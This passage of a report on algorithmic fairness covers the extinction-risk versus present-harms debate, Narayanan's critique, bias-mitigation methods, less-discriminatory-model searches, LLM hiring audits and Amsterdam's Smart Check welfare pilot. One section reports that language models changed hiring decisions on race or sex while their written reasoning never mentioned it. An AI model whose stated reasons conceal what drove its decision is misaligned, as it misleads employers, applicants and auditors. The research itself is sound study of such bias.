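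This reply is convincing about audits and accountability, but less so about the technical cause, because the health programme's model did exactly what its developer trained it to do. Correcting it required knowledge of health care and a different column of data, but no advance in controlling AI. Some remedies also address only one of the problems. A government that monitored large uses of computing power would never have noticed Rotterdam's fraud model, which was small enough for journalists to run themselves. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

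In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that cooperation fails for a deeper reason. They describe longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On this view, even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by the number of people who might ever live, outweighs any present injustice. They object that the 1 percent is a guess, and that a violation of someone's rights is not a quantity that larger ones can outweigh.

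Those are reasonable objections to longtermism, but many people who worry about extinction do not rely on it. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. The probability is open to dispute, but someone who rejects calculations about distant generations could still want governments to work on both problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or read none. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs did not consistently fall. In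 the second experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

These experiments measured people's opinions after they saw a few headlines. Surveys of the public cannot test Buolamwini's claim, which is about money and legislation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp report that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they give no matching figure for work on discrimination and no evidence of where the money would otherwise have gone. Shifting attention to present harms might not help much with discrimination either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners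 talk about nearby harms, but their examples are jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan thinks researchers and campaigners have spent a decade wrongly focused on the algorithm. He argues that an algorithm's error rates are only loosely connected to what happens to people, because the outcome also depends on the officials who use it, the rules they follow and the society around them. He sees fairness as a property of that whole arrangement, so he considers it a category error to ask whether the algorithm is fair. He tests this by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap in the COMPAS risk scores. In that case, he argues, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit in the future, and people would still disagree about whether that is just.

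Narayanan's main example of the damage is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows they have never let independent researchers check whether the products can identify good employees. Journalists who tested one tool that scores video interviews found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. No standard fairness measure captures the disadvantage to applicants for these jobs, because each measure compares only people assessed by the same system. A bias audit improves the reputation of a product that may not work, which he calls "a bandage for a bandage".

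In hiring, tests for discrimination seem to have drawn attention away from whether the software works, much as Silva and Oduro fear that tests for catastrophe will draw it away from discrimination.

The objection also concerns values. Designers of an automated system are supposed to state its goals first and then find the rule that best achieves them. In a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that public officials cannot work this way. People do not know how much they value speed against accuracy, or freedom against security, until they face specific policies that trade one for the other. Their preference in one case may not carry over to another where the sacrifice is greater. Officials therefore compare a few options, choose one and adjust it later, and they can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

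A welfare office shows what he meant. Few officials could say how many needless investigations they would accept to catch one more case of fraud. They could more easily choose between two plans:

| | People investigated | Cases of fraud found | Innocent people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Plan B | 200 | 60 | 140 |

Plan B finds 20 more cases and investigates 80 more innocent people. An office that prefers plan A shows that it considers a missed case less than four times as bad as a needless investigation. Under the threshold formula, that office would investigate only people whose risk exceeds a cutoff somewhere above 20 percent. If an investigation meant frozen payments instead of a letter, the same officials might well choose a different ratio.

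Narayanan's last point is that democratic politics, in which he includes public debate as well as elections, should decide how far a company must correct for centuries of segregation. In 2016, journalists examined the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that a formula cannot settle the question, because a fairness measure exists for almost any answer. He suspects that many advocates liked technical definitions because they seemed to avoid public debate, and he expects fierce resistance to any measure that the public would not accept.

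Instead of fair algorithms, he proposes studying and designing "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software together set goals, make policy and decide cases. Officials would work out goals while looking at what candidate models do, and would publish those goals in a form the public can understand. Researchers would also quantify choices that agencies now make by habit. For instance, suppose an office has €100,000 and help costs €100 per household. A simple rule reaches 1,000 households, 500 of them in serious need. A model that costs €20,000 leaves enough money for 800 households, so even if 60 percent of them are in serious need, it reaches only 480 such households.

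Individual decisions would need redesign too. Narayanan imagines software that can explain a decision to the person affected, accept evidence that a record is wrong, and pass unusual cases to a human. In August 2025 he thought such software was not close. Language models have improved since, but an agency using one would still have to show that people could win justified appeals against its decisions.

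### What survives the objection

"Category error" is too strong, because one part of a system can be defective regardless of the rest. The Dutch regulator found that scoring applicants by nationality was discriminatory without needing a theory of bureaucracy. Narayanan himself still thinks people can use fairness measures to diagnose a discriminatory system, but he objects to treating the measures as targets. His conclusion that the fairness movement has prevented little harm is also hard to check, because a company that quietly drops a biased product after reading the research usually leaves no public record of the kind a scandal does.

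Narayanan's appeal to democracy also needs a limit. The Dutch parliament passed the laws that ruined families, and a majority can be content with rules that burden a minority. Laws against discrimination exist partly for that reason. Since those laws also come from democratic politics, an agency that obeys them is carrying out a decision the public has already made. His argument is stronger above that legal minimum, where a designer who chooses to remove half or all of a lawful disparity is making policy without authority.

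With those limits, the objection changes the case for early action more than it defeats it. It means that a team cannot call a system fair just because it meets a fairness measure chosen at the outset. It also strengthens the argument from entrenchment, since goals, penalties and appeals are harder to revise than a model. Narayanan observes that campaigners have had much less success in winning explanations and appeals than in getting statistical gaps fixed, because appeals require staff and so reduce the savings from automation. An agency that budgets for those staff only after launch will have to pay them out of savings it has already committed elsewhere.

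Lindblom's point implies that designers cannot write down every value in advance, but they can build two or three rough versions of a system early, show officials and claimants whom each would select, and let them compare. That takes longer than picking a formula. Some advocates reply that marginalised people have waited long enough. Narayanan answers that skipping the work of persuasion is bad strategy, whatever the moral merits of their argument. His point is about new obligations, so it is no reason to delay an appeal for someone whose benefits have already stopped.

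### When waiting also does harm

Careful design takes time, and people keep making the decisions in the meantime. If an algorithm would be fairer than they are, each month of delay for testing also harms people, such as the many defendants whom the algorithm in the New York bail simulation could have kept out of jail.

A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that the new system is worse than present practice, l the monthly harm it would then do, and T the number of months before anyone removed it. If the system is better, let b be its monthly benefit. A test that lasts t months and reliably detects a bad system is worthwhile when

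p × l × T > (1 − p) × b × t.

Suppose p is 20 percent, l and b are equal, and the test takes six months. Testing is then worthwhile if a bad system would stay in use for more than two years. The Dutch model used nationality for about five years. If the agency could detect and remove a bad system within a year, it would do better to launch at once and monitor the system closely. An agency that can easily withdraw a system therefore doesn't need to delay its launch as long. It can also run the model alongside its staff for a few months without acting on the results.

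The objection assumes that the algorithm would be fairer in use, which is what the test is meant to check. In Kentucky, judges followed a risk score more readily in some counties than in others, and white defendants gained more. The objection also compares the algorithm only with present practice, not with other reforms. New York, for example, later stopped judges from setting cash bail for most minor charges, which required no prediction.

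### Systems that should not be built

Some critics would reject certain systems even if they were accurate and treated every group alike. The standard example is detaining people because they are predicted to commit crimes. Opponents say this punishes people for what they have not done, and so fails to respect them as agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan describes this view without endorsing it, and also cites a survey by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. Respondents thought even short periods in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose that much risk.

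Suppose people consider a month in jail half as bad as being robbed. Jailing a defendant for a month would then prevent more harm than it causes only if the chance of a robbery in that month were above 50 percent. Hardly any defendant is that dangerous. The calculation leaves out the effects of jail on a defendant's family and the fear that crime causes, and people who have never been to jail may misjudge how bad it is. The same calculation applies equally to a judge who decides without software.

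Refusing to build a system does not end a practice that existed before it. American judges predicted which defendants were dangerous long before they had risk scores, and they would go on doing so without them. Someone who objects to detention by prediction would have to change the law on detention. Refusal works better when the software creates a practice that would not otherwise exist, such as judging call-centre applicants by how they play a game with virtual balloons. If nobody sold that test, no applicant would have to take it. Buolamwini and the organisers of the extinction statement disagree about much else, but both want governments to keep AI out of lethal autonomous weapons.

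Rejecting a system is also easiest at the beginning, before an agency has spent money and staked its reputation on it, although Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model as late as its pilot. It is less clear whether making a bad system fairer prolongs its use. Many scholars believe that small improvements delay deeper reform, but Narayanan notes that this is difficult to test. An agency can reduce this risk by deciding before work begins which results would make it stop, and by giving that decision to someone whose budget does not depend on the launch.

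## Tests of technical methods for making systems fairer

Developers can choose from hundreds of published methods for reducing disparities between groups. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, sorts them by whether they change the data before training, the model during training, or its decisions afterwards. The timing determines when developers need to know people's protected attributes, which can affect whether a method is practical or lawful.

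### Changing the data, the model or the threshold

Before training, the team can look for a better label, which was the remedy in the American health programme. It then needs protected attributes only to check the result. If it has no better label, it can reweight its records so that some past cases count for more than others, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model. A record of someone from group a with outcome y gets the weight

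w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The top of the fraction is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it is in the records. Suppose a firm's records show that it hired 30 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women.

| | Records | Expected if sex and hiring were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
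| Men rejected | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Women hired | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Women rejected | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

In the weighted records, the firm hired 40 percent of each sex. A model trained on them may still select more men, because it also learns from facts such as years of experience, which can differ between the sexes. Reweighting makes the most sense when the records contain biased decisions. If they contain actual outcomes, such as loan repayments, the weights can hide a real difference in risk and lead the model to make wrong predictions about who can afford a loan.

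During training, the team can add a penalty for disparity. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors, whereas the penalised version minimises

error rate + λ × gap between groups.

If training minimises the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups, a model with a 12 percent error rate and a gap of 8 percentage points scores better than one with a 10 percent error rate and a gap of 20 points whenever λ is above one sixth. λ sets how much accuracy the team will give up to reduce the gap by one point. As with the weights given to different errors, data cannot determine it. A fairness constraint instead sets a limit on the gap, such as 5 points, and training looks for the most accurate model within that limit. In adversarial debiasing, designers train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalise the first model when the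 guesses are good. All these methods use protected attributes during training but not when the finished model assesses someone new.

After training, the team can keep the model's scores and set a separate threshold for each group. If a bank approves everyone who scores at least 60, it might accept 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another. Thresholds of 64 and 56 might bring both to 40 percent. The bank would have to know every applicant's group, and two people from different groups who both scored 58 would get different answers. A milder method, reject option classification, changes only decisions close to the threshold, where the model is least certain. Other methods change randomly chosen decisions until the groups' error rates match, so some people's results depend on chance.

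An organisation that does not record race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance, and many described this as standard practice. These estimates are useful for comparing groups, but they are wrong about individuals too often to be used for choosing an applicant's threshold.

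### How often the methods work

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods for making systems fairer in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counting different settings of one method separately. They used five public datasets and seven kinds of model, which gave 938 combinations of method, model and task. They ran each combination 50 times, training on 70 percent of the records and testing on the rest.

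| What the groups should have in common | Combinations in which the gap shrank significantly |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| True and false positive rates, averaged | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 24% |
| Average of the four | 46% |

Accuracy fell significantly in 66 percent of the combinations. In a quarter of individual runs, fairness and performance both got worse.

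Reweighting had the best record. It improved both fairness and performance in 27 percent of runs, and in another 50 percent it improved fairness with a smaller loss of performance than a crude benchmark. The benchmark replaces randomly chosen decisions with the most common answer, which narrows the gaps between groups by making the model's decisions equally poor for everyone. Chen and colleagues think reweighting does well because it leaves the facts and labels in the records unchanged. Another method, which rewrites the data to obscure group membership, improved fairness more often than any other but greatly reduced performance in 89 percent of cases.

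Methods often improved the measure they targeted but worsened another. One version of reject option classification aims to equalise selection rates between groups. It worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3 percent of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6 percent. A team that reports only the measure it optimised will therefore tend to overstate its success.

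These percentages show how often a method helped, but not by how much. The losses in accuracy are also hard to interpret where the label is doubtful. For example, ProPublica's COMPAS data, one of the five datasets, records arrests rather than crimes.

The tests used people who were not in the training data but came from the same datasets. Gains measured this way may not hold in another city or a later year. Johari (2026), in *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems*, cites earlier research in which the results of fairness methods were sensitive to the make-up of the data and to how researchers prepared it. Chen and colleagues would have liked to test systems in real use, but the owners rarely release the code or data. One of the datasets they used instead is a 1994 census extract, which researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

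### Searching among equally accurate models

A team can train many models and choose among them instead of correcting one. Models with the same accuracy can make mistakes about different people. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 25 of each would repay. The two models below each refuse ten people who would have repaid and make no other mistakes.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
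|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 15 | 90% | 20 points |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 90% | 0 points |

Under American law, a firm that can justify a disparity by a business need can still lose if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the need about as well with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that firms should have to make reasonable efforts to find them.

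In a simple search for a fairer model, the team first sets a minimum acceptable accuracy. It then trains the same kind of model many times, changing only something random, such as which records each run draws. It discards the models that are not accurate enough, measures the gap between groups for each remaining model on records kept out of training, and picks the model with the smallest gap. It then has to check that model on a third set of records, because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually small partly by chance.

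Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested this kind of search with 100 models at a time. On new records from the census data, the chosen model's gap in selection rates between groups was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. Performance improved slightly for one type of model. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, where the gap was already small, none of the reductions was statistically significant. An easy search can therefore bring a modest benefit, but these results do not support a claim as strong as "nearly all cases".

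Much larger differences between models are possible. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on credit, housing and employment data. The best and worst models often differed by about 20 percentage points in their gaps between groups, but usually by less than five in accuracy. These are the extremes among thousands of models, each trained on a few thousand records at most. Hays and colleagues expect retraining to make less difference with larger datasets, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more.

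Firms object that such a search could go on for ever. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. If c is the cost of training another model and b is the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one point, the firm can stop when

(chance that the next model is better) × (average improvement if it is) ≤ c/b.

The firm does not know the two quantities on the left, but it can use the models it has already trained to calculate an upper limit for their product with, for example, 95 percent confidence. Suppose the smallest gap so far is 8 points and the next model has at most a 1 percent chance of beating it. No improvement can exceed 8 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.08 points. If another model costs $100 and the firm values a point at $1,000, c/b is 0.1, which is more than the expected gain, so the firm can stop. In the experiments, the gain from each extra model had almost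 vanished after about 60 models, and training one cost a small fraction of a cent. The rule does not determine what b should be, but stopping early shows that a firm places little value on a smaller gap.

### Exact searches and their limits

Random retraining can miss a better model. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, instead search all possible linear models. A linear model adds up an applicant's characteristics with fixed weights and approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. Their program looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The model must refuse no more good borrowers overall, and approve no more bad ones, than the lender's current model. If the program finds no such model, the lender has evidence that no alternative of this kind exists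 for those records.

One audit of 10,459 credit applications compared people who had little credit history with everyone else. Credit history is not a protected attribute, but lenders use it in internal audits because it is related to several that are.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in good borrowers refused | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% |
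| Bad borrowers approved | 9.6% | 8.6% |

The comparison favors the alternative because the program fitted it to the same records used to calculate these figures, while the current model was trained on different ones. This problem was serious in the German credit data, where the program had only about 200 people and 56 characteristics to work with. Its alternative refused none of the good borrowers, while the current model refused 36 percent. With so many characteristics and so few people, a program can find weights that work for those people but not for others. Gillis and colleagues also ran a fairer test on records that neither model had been trained on, and the gains held in 15 of 18 audits.

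Laufer and colleagues show why a court could not rely on past records alone. Someone who already knows the outcomes can always write a rule that looks perfect. For instance, a rule could accept only the past applicants who repaid, and then everyone who applied later. It would have perfect accuracy on the first group of records and no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court must judge whether it is reasonable to expect an alternative model to work on new people, and should be more sceptical of complicated models than of simple ones. A lender acting in good faith will also sometimes reject the model that later turns out best. In one of their tests, the search picked the model with the smallest disparity on new data only 37 percent of the time.

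A firm might also argue that a smaller gap must cost it accuracy. Let a model's usefulness be its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is now the cost of accepting unqualified people. Laufer and colleagues prove that a model with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists unless the current model's usefulness is above

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' base rates, with p₁ the higher. With 1,000 people in each group, base rates of 40 and 20 percent and λ equal to 1, the limit is 0.86. A model that accepts 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people scores 0.6, so the firm cannot claim that an alternative is mathematically impossible. However, the proof assumes advance knowledge of every applicant's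 outcome, so it does not show that a lender could build the alternative from the information it has.

The last limit is that nobody knows a computationally efficient general method for finding the least discriminatory model, even with full information about the population. Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with the same information can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes. Computational difficulty therefore excuses a firm for missing a tiny improvement but not a large one.

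### How lenders search in practice

Most of the lenders' search methods Black and colleagues heard about are much cruder. Staff remove one variable, retrain the model, look at the disparity and then try another. This does little when a model has many weak proxies, since removing one leaves the rest. Only a few interviewees described training thousands of candidates and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some institutions instead accept an alternative if its performance is within the current model's margin of error, or if it at least beats an earlier version of their system.

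Compliance staff often lose the argument over whether two models perform equally well. One interviewee described modellers who treated a difference in the sixth decimal place of an accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives can also reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk.

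### Instructions to language models

An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants can try telling the model not to discriminate, which is simpler than retraining it. Earlier experiments suggested that this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated those experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and then made the task more realistic.

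Researchers ran paired audits in which models decided whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The gaps in interview rates between groups almost disappeared when the prompt contained little other information. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

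The results were hard to predict from the prompt's wording. When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the Meta text's praise of diversity was responsible, but removing it made little difference.

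Reading the models' explanations did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Removing names would not have been enough, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college.

A preference that comes and goes with the phrasing of a prompt treats individual applicants arbitrarily and gives no group dependable help. Some people may be less troubled when it favors groups that employers have long disadvantaged, but an employer that wants such a preference can adopt one openly and defend it. The experiment is also discouraging for fairness training. Karvonen and Marks note that developers have prioritized reducing bias by race and sex, yet what the models had learned about fairness did not fully carry over even to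 a slightly more realistic version of a familiar test. The researchers expect biases that have had less attention to be more common.

### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. To find a direction for race, the researchers ran the model on texts about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, with some rescaling. They did the same for sex.

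They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If texts about White people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets every activation's position along it to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The edit applies at every word and in every layer. Setting the position to zero instead damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

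The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college experiment, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts. A different technique, tried earlier by Nguyen and Tan, had removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts. The side effects of the edit were mostly small. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three models and by 3.7 points for the smallest.

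Employers cannot easily use this method with the leading commercial models, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations. The researchers applied it only to four models that anyone can download. They also tested only two racial groups and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions, and did not check whether the edited models still chose the better-qualified candidates. The edit also does not address unequal schooling or work history. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different gaps. An employer testing a newer model should still use the full prompt it plans to use in practice.

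### The objection that correction is unequal treatment

Many of these methods use race or sex to reduce a disparity. Critics object that this is itself discrimination. The objection applies most clearly to separate thresholds, where two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

Whether those two people are alike depends on what the scores mean. Suppose a score of 58 in one group and 62 in the other both correspond to an 80 percent chance of repayment. A single threshold of 60 would treat equally reliable borrowers differently, and separate thresholds would correct the mistake. But if a score of 58 means the same chance of repayment in both groups, separate thresholds accept one person and refuse another who is just as likely to repay. A lender would need another justification for that, such as past injustice that lowered one group's scores.

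According to Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, British law draws a similar distinction between real differences in risk, which a decision-maker may sometimes rely on, and errors in a model's estimate of that risk, for which its makers are responsible. When records are biased, an error can look exactly like a real difference. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, so a well-meant correction can be unlawful. Sargeant and Magnusson think that forcing equal results where real differences exist would most likely be unlawful. But courts also recognise that identical treatment can disadvantage a protected group, and that equality sometimes requires treating people differently.

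The objection applies less to reweighting and penalties, because the finished model uses one rule for everyone. Many American lenders still avoid these methods because they believe the law forbids any use of protected attributes in building a model, though some academics dispute this. Several lenders in Black and colleagues' study do not let their modellers see data on race, or even the results of fairness tests. Compliance staff may tell modellers to change a model without being able to say what is wrong with it. One engineer, who wanted to deal with fairness during development rather than afterwards, left a firm partly because of this separation. Another lender lets its modellers use a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how many times they can use it so that they cannot work out the underlying data.

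Choosing between equally accurate models is easier to defend. In the earlier example, replacing model A with model B shifts five loans from men who would have repaid to women who would also have repaid. The men could complain that sex influenced the choice of model. But if the models differ only in which records were randomly selected for training, those men had their advantage under model A only by chance, and the lender has no business reason to preserve it.

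## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Researchers have tested most fairness methods on stored records, but Amsterdam used one on people who were applying for welfare. The city's model, Smart Check, selected applications for investigation. Its developers chose a fairness measure in advance, tested the model for bias, corrected the training data and then ran the model on live applications for three months in 2023. Independent evaluations of public systems in use are rare (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026), and Smart Check is the closest thing to a field test of fairness by design. The pilot went badly. Investigations increased, and the model showed a bias in the opposite direction to the one its developers thought they had removed.

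### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). From 2019 the city developed the Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

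The model used 15 variables, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each variable:

log(r / (1 − r)) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where r is the risk score. Staff could therefore see how much each fact had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one enforcement employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third person decided on the benefit.

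The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled each application as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that these judgments were subjective. More than half of the training records had the "investigation-worthy" label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but it stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the design, which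 the council gave in the early meetings.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. But the council's opposition was not unusual. In a study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions even when researchers offered them a hypothetical right of appeal.

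### Choosing which mistakes to equalise

The city decided that every group should have the same false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in the group who is wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficient the predictions were more than how they affected vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical because an agency can calculate it without investigating anyone the model did not flag.

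Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the model before the city corrected it. The base rates in the last row are calculated from these measures. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group whose applications were in order, which is 40.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 53.0 percent for Dutch applicants.

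| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate (derived) | 59.7% | 47.0% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off on the false discovery rate, because flags on their applications were more often wrong. The size of the disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants also depends on the measure. The share of applicants wrongly flagged was 29 percent higher for non-Dutch than for Dutch applicants, but 70 percent higher when counting only those whose applications were in order.

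Equal false positive shares would therefore have left some inequality between innocent Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. With these base rates, a model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group would flag 28 percent of innocent Dutch applicants and 37 percent of innocent non-Dutch ones. None of these measures establishes whether a system is lawful. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) observes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

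Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind the four measures. The base rates suggest that the data came from past investigations, since more than half of the training records carried the label. But the 29 percent difference in false positive shares also matches the roughly 30 percent difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Either way, the table is not evidence that half of Amsterdam's ordinary applicants had done something wrong.

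### The correction and the pilot

In that trial, staff rechecked the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before launching a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

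The training data may explain the contrast. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would then learn to rate similar applicants as low-risk.

The team reweighted the training records by nationality. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants whose files were in order. The team did not try to correct other differences. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

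The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents.

Unequal base rates make it impossible to equalize every measure at once, but all the gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose Amsterdam had found better data that halved the wrong flags in both groups of the table, while the model caught as many true cases as before.

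| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | Half as many wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

Reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, so it was much more likely to shift unfairness from one group to another than to reduce it. The harm to parents resulted from this particular correction and was not mathematically inevitable.

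The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the people it flagged were about as likely to have a problem with their application as those flagged by caseworkers. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot.

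### Why the bias reversed

Poor calibration explains the extra investigations. If half of the training records are investigation-worthy but only 7 percent of live applications are, the model's scores will be far too high. Assuming that nothing else differs between the two populations, one can correct a score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) / (0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.096.

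Those odds mean that someone who only just crossed the 0.56 threshold had about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. To select people with an actual chance of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have solved this problem.

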